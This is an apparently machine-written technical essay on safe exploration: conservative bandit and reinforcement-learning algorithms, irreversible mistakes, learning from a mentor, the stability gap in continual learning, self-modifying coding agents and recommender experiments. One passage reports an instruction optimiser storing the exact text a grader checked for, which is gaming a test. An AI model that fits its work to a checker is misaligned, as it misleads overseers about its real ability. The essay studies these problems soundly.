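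The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment that fit the data so far. It chooses a new policy using the most favourable model and checks that policy against the limit on loss using the least favourable one. If the policy fails the check, the system uses the baseline for that stretch of time. Regret over T steps grows like √T, as it would without the limit, although the system may use the baseline for on the order of √T steps. In a simulated stock-control problem, CUCRL2 kept to the limit throughout the first 15,000 steps, while the same algorithm without the check often broke it.

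Building such models is practical only for fairly small problems. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) avoid them in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* by estimating a new policy's performance from records of earlier policies. They give more weight to past runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. This requires policies similar enough for their runs to overlap, and the limit on loss still applies only to the running total.

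Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, apply the limit to each episode separately, such as a robot's walk from start to finish. A system can then no longer use good performance in early episodes to offset losses in later ones. At each step, their algorithm, StepMix, follows the exploratory policy with some probability and the baseline otherwise. It sets that probability so that the episode's expected reward stays above the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. The caution again adds a separate term to the regret. If κ is the loss allowed per episode, the term grows like 1/κ², so halving the allowed loss quadruples it.

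StepMix limits the loss in expected reward, but individual results can be much worse. In an episode with a single decision, a 5% chance of an action that earns nothing leaves the expected reward at 95% of the baseline's. Every user then faces the same small risk, which seems fairer than giving 52 users in a row the untested option, but about one user in twenty may still get nothing.

Xu and colleagues' own version is stricter within an episode, because a good step cannot make up for a bad one. The sum of all expected shortfalls against the baseline must stay below a fixed amount. They also update the baseline as the system learns. Once the data show that a treatment works well, the system must use that treatment or one only slightly worse.

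An allowance this tight may run out early in each episode, and the system would then never learn about situations that arise later. The algorithm records the situation in which it had to stop exploring, resumes exploring from there in a later episode, and joins the pieces into the equivalent of one fully exploratory episode. In tests on sepsis and HIV treatment tasks, it learned as efficiently as existing methods and broke the limit much less often. The proof assumes that every policy reaches every situation fairly quickly, and that no single exploratory action uses more than half the allowance, which rules out a drug that could kill the patient at the first dose.

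The strictest limit applies to every action. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) require each action's expected reward to be at least (1 − α) times that of the baseline action in the same round. When the system is too uncertain to choose freely, it explores by changing the baseline action slightly, as a doctor might vary a standard dose by a few per cent. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, so the system can estimate the weights from these small changes and predict the results of actions it has never tried. It needs these cautious actions only about ln T times in T rounds.

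This does not work when the options have nothing in common. The coding assistant cannot know that users will keep at least 76% of its tidier edits until it has tried some, so a limit on every action would forbid the first trial. Moradipari and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their limit prevents harm to any single patient. The limit covers the expected result of a treatment, and a patient can respond far worse than expected.

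A limit on average loss can still let individual agents lose a lot, even when it applies to every action. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), several agents with different rewards share each action, and the limit applies to their average reward. Suppose the baseline gives each of two agents a reward of 1. An action that gives one agent 1.9 and the other 0 averages 0.95, so it counts as safe when α is 5%.

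A developer can also apply the limit to the rewards that the system actually receives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does this for a baseline that gives a known, constant reward. Wu and colleagues guarantee such a limit when an adversary chooses the other rewards, by letting the system explore only when it would stay within the limit even if it received nothing in that round. The extra regret in their bound then grows like 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀), though they do not know whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

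### A limit on the recorded loss

All of these guarantees concern the reward that the system records. Suppose users keep 82% of the tidier edits and 80% of the minimal ones, but only because the tidier code looks more professional. Only 70% of the tidier edits work, compared with 80% of the minimal ones. The algorithm calculates that each tidier edit adds 0.06 to the budget, so it will move all users to the tidier style and never register a breach, even as the share of working edits falls well below the 76% that the limit was supposed to protect. More data will not correct this, because the algorithm's ranges allow for chance variation in the recorded reward, not for the difference between that reward and the share of edits that work.

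The baseline figure can also be wrong. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still assumes, like much of the earlier work, that the learner knows the baseline's reward in every round. The usual justification is that the company has years of data on the baseline, but those data come from past requests, which may differ from current ones. Suppose users kept 80% of the baseline's edits last year but would now keep only 65% because their requests have become harder. A new style whose edits users keep 74% of the time is a clear improvement, but it falls short of the 76% threshold. The algorithm therefore counts every use of the new style as a loss and keeps returning to the baseline, which now performs worse.

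A variant by Wu and colleagues estimates the baseline's reward from its own results without changing the order of the regret. It too assumes that the rate stays constant. A conservative algorithm is therefore useful after the developer has decided what counts as a good result and how to measure it, but it cannot help with those decisions.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The budget in the bandit example works because a failed trial affects only one round. The reinforcement-learning versions allow for longer effects, but CUCRL2 and Xu and colleagues' algorithm assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the system can get from any situation to any other whatever policy it follows. Without this assumption, a single trial can leave the system in a situation from which it can't recover.

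Suppose a system runs for T steps and has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. It also has an untested action that permanently sets the reward to 1 per step in one possible world and 0 in the other. This is a variant of the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025). Compared with the best policy, the system loses 0.5T in the good world if it never tries the untested action, and 0.5T in the bad world if it tries it at the first step.

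Waiting does not help, because the safe action gives no information about the untested one. If the system first tries the untested action at step s, its regret is 0.5(s − 1) in the good world and 0.5(T − s + 1) in the bad one. These add up to 0.5T whatever s is. If the system picks s at random, its expected regrets in the two worlds also add up to 0.5T, so at least one of them is 0.25T or more. In the ordinary bandit problem the average regret per step can shrink to zero, but here it cannot do so in both worlds.

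A budget does not help either. If a system with a 5% limit builds up its budget over 1,000 safe steps and then ends up in the bad world, it stays within the limit for 52 more steps and exceeds it from then on.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are, in every environment that a computer could simulate. This is a weak standard, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by making the best of the trap. They assume that the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to bring about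 its own destruction.

The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it stopped trying one after 50 attempts. Its experience would fit an environment in which the 51st attempt brings maximum reward forever, and in that environment the agent would fall short of the standard. So it must try again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

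This is a strong argument against one standard of success, but a developer can set a weaker standard that some learners might still meet. Cohen and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian agent, which weighs every possible environment by its probability, may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. In the two-world example, such an agent would try the untested action only if it thought the good world more likely than the bad one, so its decision would depend entirely on beliefs it could not safely test.

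Developers can sometimes make mistakes reversible. A coding assistant can practise on a copy of the customer's database, where a wrong deletion does no lasting harm. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents letting children explore where they might break an arm but not their neck. If the assistant deleted the customer's actual data, restoring an earlier checkpoint of the model would not recover it. Developers can also give the system enough knowledge in advance, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy that is certain to be safe. But Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general systems will encounter situations in use that no test environment contained.

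### Learning from a mentor

A mentor can supply information that the system cannot safely get for itself. In the two-world example, one question is enough if the mentor knows which world the system is in. If the mentor does not know and stays with the safe action, the system can do the same. It then gives up 0.5T in the good world but has no regret relative to the mentor. Most of the guarantees below compare the system with its mentor rather than with the best possible policy.

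Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to its mentor. It starts with a probability for each environment it might be in and for each policy the mentor might have, and updates these probabilities as it observes results. At each step it hands the decision to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its expected later beliefs and its present ones. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

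Two theorems describe its long-run behaviour. The probability β(t) that Mentee hands over the decision at step t tends to zero. And if V(t) is the expected future reward of Mentee's policy and Vₘ(t) that of the mentor's, both from Mentee's position at step t, then

lim inf [V(t) − Vₘ(t)] ≥ 0 as t → ∞.

Both statements hold with probability 1. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's real policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, that it has only a finite amount to learn about them, and that rewards in the distant future count for little. The first result follows because Mentee cannot keep gaining a fixed amount of information forever when the total is finite. The second follows because Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate. If it kept earning less than the mentor would, it would notice and change its behaviour.

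The theorem compares Mentee with its mentor from Mentee's current position, so it still holds if Mentee has already fallen into a trap from which the mentor would do no better. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety overall. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor, but it may still generalise badly and end in disaster while doing what it believes is best. They tested an approximate version on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, using a mentor that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and than three agents that explored for themselves, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

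Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) address the risk of disaster directly in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, the system sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the system tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. The product is the right measure because it gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every step. If a system is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 steps, its payoffs add up to 999 out of 1,000, but its chance of getting through all the steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the system's.

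The first theorem shows that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case any system either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which a system can learn to manage alone. As the number of steps grows, both the regret and the share of steps with a question tend to zero. The system must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The formal condition uses standard measures of complexity, the Littlestone dimension or, if the inputs are sufficiently random, the VC dimension. The theorem also requires what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. For any two inputs x and x′,

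|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where m(x) is the mentor's action for x, μ is the payoff and L is a constant. Put simply, what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as what the mentor would do now. The system can then act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones.

Local generalisation is a demanding assumption for software, because changing one character in a database command can make it delete a table. The theorem requires a representation of the inputs in which the two versions of such a command are far apart. The developer has to believe that L exists, although the system does not need its value.

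A coding assistant that never edits anything avoids catastrophe but isn't useful. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore adds ordinary rewards to the problem. In its environment, some actions are irreversible and the number of possible situations is infinite. Regret here is the difference between the mentor's and the system's expected total reward when both start from the same place and each follows its own path. Falling into a trap therefore counts against the system for the rest of the run, unlike in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under local generalisation and the standard learning assumptions, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. The system's average reward therefore approaches the mentor's, and the system asks questions less and less often.

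Progress can be very slow, however. If n numbers describe each situation, the regret bound grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1, halving the bound on the average loss per step takes 16 times as many steps. With n = 10, it takes about four million times as many, and a realistic description of a software project needs far more than ten numbers. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle under its assumptions, but a developer cannot use it to determine when an assistant will be ready to work unsupervised.

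### What the mentor has to know

Cohen and colleagues argue that the mentor can be far from optimal and only has to be trustworthy about the dangers that matter. This is their reply to the objection that these models assume the hard part is already solved, because the mentor already knows the correct action. They would choose a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery. In their simulation, the mentor had information about where the traps were but none about where to find rewards, and Mentee still learned to outperform it.

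Both papers by Plaut and colleagues also allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but they then guarantee only that the system will match the mentor. This guarantee means little if the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. They add that their bounds include rates, so a developer with an imperfect mentor could still estimate how quickly the system becomes unsafe.

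Stronger assumptions about the mentor allow a stronger result. According to Plaut and colleagues (2025), Kosoy proved in 2019 that a system can approach the best possible performance if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The proof assumes finitely many situations and possible environments.

These replies are persuasive where avoiding disaster is easier than doing well. A database administrator may not know the best way to restructure a table but does know not to delete it without a backup. Cohen and colleagues agree that it is better to let the mentor veto dangerous commands if the mentor can recognise them, but they doubt that mentors always can. An administrator may never have caused a certain kind of failure only because it takes a long and unusual series of steps, and might approve those steps if the assistant proposed them.

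The replies are weaker where nobody has relevant experience. The system asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has seen before, and such situations may also be new to the mentor. In the 2024 model, the mentor nevertheless has one fixed action for every input, so the model doesn't cover mentors who disagree with one another or are unsure.

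## Laboratory experiments on temporary drops

A system's own updates can damage what it has already learned, even when its exploration is limited and a mentor advises it. Researchers can observe this damage in the laboratory by testing a neural network after every training step. They have found that networks often lose old skills abruptly when they start a new task, then regain some or all of them. This happens even when training continues on every old task, and in some cases a different sequence of updates would have avoided the loss.

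### The stability gap

Researchers in continual learning usually train a network on one task after another and test it only at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested after every update, a single small adjustment of the weights. In their Split-MiniImagenet experiment, a network learned to sort photographs into 100 categories, five at a time. The researchers used experience replay, storing a small sample of earlier photographs and mixing it into later training.

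At the end, the network's accuracy averaged 32.9% across the 20 tasks. To capture the worst moments along the way, De Lange and colleagues calculated an average minimum accuracy. After k tasks it equals

(m(1) + m(2) + … + m(k − 1)) / (k − 1),

where m(i) is the lowest accuracy on task i in any test after the network finished learning that task. With a test every 1,000 updates, the figure was 3.6%. With a test after every update, it was 0.5%. Random guessing among 100 categories would be right 1% of the time, so at the low points the network had practically stopped giving the old answers.

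The two kinds of figure are not strictly comparable. The 32.9% includes the last task, which the network had just learned, while the minimum covers only the 19 earlier ones. The tasks also reached their lowest accuracy at different times, so no single version of the network necessarily performed that badly on all of them. Some of the loss lasted. On average, accuracy on an earlier task ended 32.3 percentage points below its level just after the network had learned it.

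De Lange and colleagues named this sharp drop and partial or full recovery the stability gap. It is larger when the new task is less like the old one. In another experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits at three angles. The average minimum accuracy was 94.3% when each new task turned the digits by a further 10 degrees, and 69.2% when each turned them by a further 80 degrees. The final average accuracy differed by only 6.6 points, so a developer who tested only at the end would have missed most of the difference in minimum accuracy.

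Their explanation starts from how training works. At each update, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how small changes to the weights would alter the error. With replay, it combines two gradients:

∇L = α∇L_new + (1 − α)∇L_old,

where L_new is the error on the new task, L_old is the error on the stored examples, and α sets the balance between them. When a new task begins, the network already does well on the old examples, so ∇L_old is close to zero. The first updates therefore follow the new task almost alone. They damage the old skills, L_old rises, its gradient grows, and training starts to repair the damage. On this account, replay works partly by teaching the network again what it has just lost.

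The same reasoning applies to methods that penalise weights for moving away from their old values, because the penalty has no effect until the weights have moved. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) fits this reasoning less well. In the experiments its gap was larger than that of ordinary replay, even though GEM changes any update that appears likely to raise the error on stored examples. De Lange and colleagues only partly explain this result.

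### The route between two good versions

An invented model with only two weights, x and y, shows how a drop can occur even with perfect information about the old task. Its error is (x − y)² on the old task and (x − 1)² on the new one. The model starts at x = y = 0, where it does the old task perfectly, and training reduces the sum of the two errors. At the start, changing y alone would not reduce either error, so the first step moves only x, say to 0.5. The old task's error rises from 0 to 0.25. The next step moves y to 0.25, which cuts that error to about 0.06. Eventually both weights reach 1, where both errors are zero. If x and y had risen together, the old task's error would have stayed at zero.

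Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, showed that accuracy also drops in real networks when they train on all the old data. They trained a network on five groups of images in turn, each time using all the training data from every group so far. Accuracy on the first group still fell severely whenever a new group arrived. A larger or better-chosen store of old examples therefore cannot remove the stability gap by itself.

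Hess and colleagues argue that researchers should also change the route that training takes through the possible weights. Earlier work suggests that better routes exist. It found that a straight line of intermediate weights can connect a network trained on one task to the network it becomes after further training on all tasks, and that the old task's error stays low along this line. Finding such a route during training is harder. Hess and colleagues combined replay with GEM's rule for changing updates, but this brought no clear and consistent benefit.

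*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) reported the same pattern in systems that learn from reward. The systems learned three simulated pole-balancing tasks with the same physics and rewards. Each task scrambled the sensor readings differently, and a label identified the task. The systems kept practising all earlier tasks in equal proportions. Pusch and colleagues ran four standard algorithms (DQN, DDPG, SAC and SAC-D) with 50 random seeds each and tested them as often as every 15 steps.

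With all four algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one change of task and then recovered partly or fully. The standard set-up cleared the stored experience at each change, but the drop still occurred when the researchers kept that experience. It also occurred when they reset the exploration settings.

Pusch and colleagues then tested the straight paths between checkpoints. If θ₁ is the list of weights after the first task and θ₂ the list after the second, the points between them are

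θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, for λ from 0 to 1.

At λ = 0.5, for example, every weight is halfway between its two values. The researchers measured the system's reward on the first task at many such points. For SAC and SAC-D, the average reward stayed close to the checkpoints' level all along the line, although it had dropped sharply during training. Weights that performed well on the first task therefore existed all the way between the two checkpoints, and the drop came from the route that training took.

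For DQN and DDPG, the reward also fell along the straight line, though a curved path might still avoid the drop. Even for SAC, the test does not provide a safer way to train, because a developer can draw the line only after training has reached its end point.

### Lost behaviour and surviving knowledge

A network can stop giving the right answers while still holding most of the information it needs to give them. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its final layer turns those numbers into a label. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) kept the representations but replaced the final layer with a rule that assigns each picture to the category with the nearest average representation.

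In one experiment, accuracy on old tasks fell by as much as 54% of its starting value with the ordinary final layer, but by at most 14% with the rule. The rule's averages were computed from all the earlier training pictures, which a deployed system may no longer have. With only 2,000 stored pictures, the drop was still only 24%. Most of the drop therefore came from the final layer, and the representations remained usable.

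Language models also show a stability gap when developers continue training them on large amounts of new text. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) reports that mixing in 5–15% of earlier material consistently preserves general abilities, but that theory does not yet explain the initial dip well. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that even without a change of task, scores on individual tasks fluctuate between checkpoints of an ordinary training run, and that combining several checkpoints makes those scores steadier. A drop from one checkpoint to the next may therefore be only this fluctuation.

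Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured the loss of behaviour separately from the loss of underlying knowledge. They trained a small language model on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable ways to express each symbol, then continued training on text that used only half of those expressions. The model soon almost stopped producing the missing expressions, but it could still interpret them when they appeared in a text and predict what came next. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

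Luo and colleagues attribute the fast loss of behaviour to a consistent signal in the new data, which pushes the weights the same way at every update. They attribute the slower loss of knowledge to random variation between batches of data, which pushes the weights back and forth. With their training method, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, so after t updates consistent pushes have moved it by about ηt, but random ones by only about η√t. The time needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for consistent pushes and 1/η² for random ones. Halving the learning rate should double the time until the behaviour disappears and quadruple the time until the knowledge does, and runs at three learning rates fitted this prediction.

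A second experiment used real languages. The researchers trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. The model largely stopped writing French long before the hundredth update, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. It recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before then, but relearned it much less well if they reintroduced it later. English and Turkish gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a publicly available coding model, the separation between lost output and deteriorating representations appeared only in limited cases, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to commercial assistants.

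If it does apply, a temporary loss can become a lasting one while the developer waits. The developer cannot tell this from the score alone, because the model no longer shows the old behaviour in either case, but could find out by briefly training a copy on the old material and seeing how quickly the skill returns. The finding also makes safety training less reassuring, because a model that no longer shows an unwanted behaviour may still have the knowledge behind it.

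### Prompts, memory and weights compared

A developer can leave a model's weights alone and change only its instructions, but this can also cause forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one language model, Qwen3-8B, which learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the instructions after reviewing the model's mistakes, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage.

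SDFT preserved the model's skills best. It changes the weights but uses the model's previous version as a teacher to keep the new version close to it. It was the only method to finish at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks. Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the measured forgetting may have been a change in how the model wrote its answers rather than a loss of skill.

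*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA's stored instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195 as it learned from one set of computer tasks and then another. They included lessons for named tasks, with specific file paths and error messages, and in one case the exact text that the checking program looked for. Lessons this specific can raise the score on the same tasks without helping on others.

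One apparent loss in the same comparison of eight methods came from how it was measured. The researchers trained models on facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and checked whether they still knew facts that had not changed. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers then removed changes that were only reformatting or otherwise ambiguous, rewrote the questions and gave credit for partly correct answers. On the revised test, SDFT's score stayed level with the untrained model's, but SDFT had not learned the changed facts. Because the researchers changed the data and the scoring together, it is unclear which produced the apparent loss.

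Keeping memory separate from the model can avoid an initial drop, at least on average. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a frozen model a store of short written rules and had it handle 97 banking requests four times each, with another language model playing the customers. The comparison system could search about 700 policy documents but kept no memory between attempts. The system with memory succeeded 1.6 times as often as the comparison system when the only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when the correct sequence of actions was supplied after each failure.

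The systems with memory started level with the comparison system and then improved. But the model that learned from success or failure alone failed about one in eight of the requests it had handled correctly in the previous round. Some of those failures may be chance, since a language model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. The overall gains also come from favourable conditions, in which the same requests returned each round and the feedback was always right. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

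### Keeping versions that score worse

In these experiments, the drop is a side effect that researchers would like to remove. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, instead built a system that keeps lower-scoring versions of itself, because a worse version may lead to a better one. The system rewrites the tools and procedures around a language model, whose weights stay frozen. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks.

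The system starts with one coding agent. In each round it selects a parent, which studies its own failures and edits a copy of its own code. The copy goes into an archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. An agent that solves a share a of the tasks and already has n working offspring is selected with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no offspring gets about 0.12, so the search tries it slightly more often.

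After 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On the full Polyglot set, the best agent solved 30.7%. The line of versions that led to the best SWE-bench agent dipped below its parent's score twice, at rounds 4 and 56. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with other rules:

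| Rule | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Build on any archived version | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always build on the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always build on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Build on any version, but let the original agent make every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

When the system always built on its best version, it missed improvements that it could reach only after a temporary drop in performance. When it always built on its latest version, it had no way to return to a better one after a drop, and it made no progress on Polyglot. The archive did better than both because the system could build on a worse version for a while and still keep the better ones.

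The evidence for this is only suggestive. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The agents' scores are also imprecise. A score of 20% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about five points, so a small dip early in the search could be due to chance.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports the result, though it comes from partly the same team. In this follow-up, the system could also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Its gains on Polyglot were comparable, and it also improved at tasks such as reviewing research papers, but it made little or no progress without the archive. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, extends the idea by guiding the search with a measure of a version together with all its descendants (its clade),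 according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### When a shadow copy is enough

None of these drops affected a customer. Nearly half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could no longer edit code properly, but they ran in isolated environments and only test tasks failed. The researchers could experiment this way because they already had a way to judge each result, such as labels for the photographs, a simulated pole or automatic tests for a software repair.

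A developer with the same kind of information can let a shadow copy go through the drop and release it only after it has recovered and passed its regression tests. This works whether or not a smoother training route exists, so the developer does not have to solve the stability gap first. But it does not repair a lasting loss, so a copy trained like the network in the photograph experiment would still end up far worse at its earlier tasks.

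Training a shadow copy takes extra computing and delays improvements. Suppose a coding assistant needs two days of training to learn a new web framework. If the deployed assistant were trained directly, the share of its database edits that users keep would fall from 70% to 55% during those two days, while the share for the new framework would rise at once from 20% to 60%. If the assistant makes 900 database edits and 100 framework edits a day, using a shadow copy would save 270 kept database edits over the two days and lose 80 kept framework edits. If it makes 500 of each a day, the copy would save 150 and lose 400.

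In the second case, updating the live system gives the better total, but database users get worse performance while others benefit. The developer could instead send framework requests to the copy and leave database requests with the old version. This avoids both losses if the assistant can reliably tell the two kinds of request apart. Hess and colleagues note the same condition for networks that reserve separate parts for separate tasks, and add that in such networks, learning one task helps less with another.

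A shadow copy cannot supply information that only real users can give, such as whether programmers would keep its tidier edits. In Lai and Robbins's theorem, edits that no user has responded to provide no evidence for distinguishing the two possible worlds. Simulated customers, like those in the banking experiment, can expose many mistakes, but their responses come from another language model, and real customers may want something else.

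Many updates involve both kinds of loss. Using the shadow copy can keep users from seeing the drop while the assistant learns the new framework, but the developer can only find out whether programmers like the resulting edits by showing the edits to some of them. Releasing the new version to 1% of users first limits how many people a bad version affects, but a trial is still needed, and those users bear its risk.

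## Measurements in services that learn from their users

Several companies have measured the losses and gains from exploration on real users, though rarely both in the same experiment. Their figures suggest that exploration can cause little loss on average when a bad trial does little harm. They include much less information about how many bad versions reached users, or for how long.

### Handing control to a fallback rule

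*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) studied learning in computer systems whose workload keeps changing. One test case was a simulated proxy that passes web requests to ten servers. If a request takes too long, the proxy sends a duplicate to a second server and uses whichever answer arrives first. Sending duplicates early helps requests that are stuck on a slow server, but adds work for every server. Twice a second, the learner chose whether to send duplicates and how long to wait before doing so. The simulation used realistic workloads from records of a company's production systems, but involved no actual customers.

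Exploration in this system could lengthen the queues until every request took longer than 300 milliseconds, the longest waiting time the learner could choose. The proxy then duplicated every request, which made the queues even longer. Only turning duplication off could clear the backlog, but the queues grew so fast that the learner kept encountering new situations and could not learn to do this in time. In some runs, the queues passed tens of thousands of requests and the learner never recovered.

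Hamadanian and colleagues added a fallback policy, a simple fixed rule that takes over when the system is in danger. If any queue exceeded 50 requests, the rule turned duplication off until every queue had fallen below three, and then the learner resumed. They measured the delay that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed. During exploration without the fallback, this delay could reach ten times its worst value with the fallback. Unlike conservative exploration, the fallback reacts to the system's current state and keeps no budget of past rewards, but it has no proven guarantee. It also depends on engineers knowing a reliable sign of danger and a reliable way to recover, so it cannot help with irreversible mistakes.

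A fallback also prevents the learner from practising in the situations where it most needs to improve. In a second test case, video streaming, the fallback took over whenever the viewer's buffer of downloaded video ran low. To let the learner practise, the researchers sometimes told it that the buffer was lower than it was, while the real buffer was still safe. The learner's final performance did not suffer, but this method works only because the effect of each choice on the buffer is easy to calculate.

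The temporary loss can also last for days. The proxy learner needed about 728,000 decisions, or about four days at two decisions per second, to settle on a good policy for one workload. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore kept a separate policy for each type of workload, so the system explored once for each type and could reuse the policy when that workload returned.

### What exploration gained on a video platform

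Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, measured the benefits of exploration on one of the largest short-video platforms, with billions of users. A recommender that always shows the most promising videos keeps choosing those with a good record, so new videos rarely get the chance to build one. Exploration shows some of these new videos to users.

An ordinary A/B test, which compares randomly chosen groups of users, tends to underestimate the benefit of exploration. Suppose one group gets exploratory recommendations and finds an excellent new video. Once the video does well, the standard recommender soon shows it to the other group too. Both groups then benefit, so the gain disappears from the comparison, but the loss from poor recommendations remains because only the first group received them.

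Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. In each arm of the experiment, 5% of users could see only that arm's 5% of the videos. If 5% of users had explored the whole collection, their views would have been spread too thinly to change much. The exploratory arm reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had received a set number of positive interactions, and the researchers counted only its later interactions.

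| Positive interactions after the help ended | Period | Change in the number of videos that reached this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration thus found major successes as well as videos of minor interest. In a second experiment, Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice by removing a random share of the videos from some users' recommendations for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when more videos were removed. The loss also grew over time. They conclude that adding videos through exploration should raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but removing established videos is different from adding new ones, and they acknowledge that the benefit may level off. They also measured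 satisfaction indirectly, using a model that predicts users' answers to a survey.

A third experiment measured the benefit of learning from exploration separately from the performance lost while exploring. The researchers trained one model on records from the standard recommender and another on records from an exploratory one, then used both without further exploration. Users of the second model were more satisfied, and its advantage grew over three months.

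Su and colleagues write that exploration often reduces engagement in the short term, but they do not give a figure for this loss, so readers cannot tell how long the gains took to offset it. The people who experienced the loss may not have been the ones who benefited, since much of the benefit went to later viewers and to the people who made the successful videos.

Dividing the videos also changes what the experiment measures. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a test on a live service in which two equally large groups of viewers had access to either 70% or 10% of creators. With the smaller selection, views of new content fell by 1.2% and completed views by 19.0%, while engagement with established content rose slightly. The two arms of Google's experiment had equally small selections, so the comparison between them is fair, but the effect on the full platform could be larger or smaller.

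### The price of a bad recommendation

*From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that measured the short-term loss from introducing users of the Taobao shopping app's video feed to unfamiliar categories. It tested two methods, the simpler of which inserted random videos from categories that the user had not seen recently. With this method, the number of newly discovered categories rose by 0.12% and total video views fell by 0.17%, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

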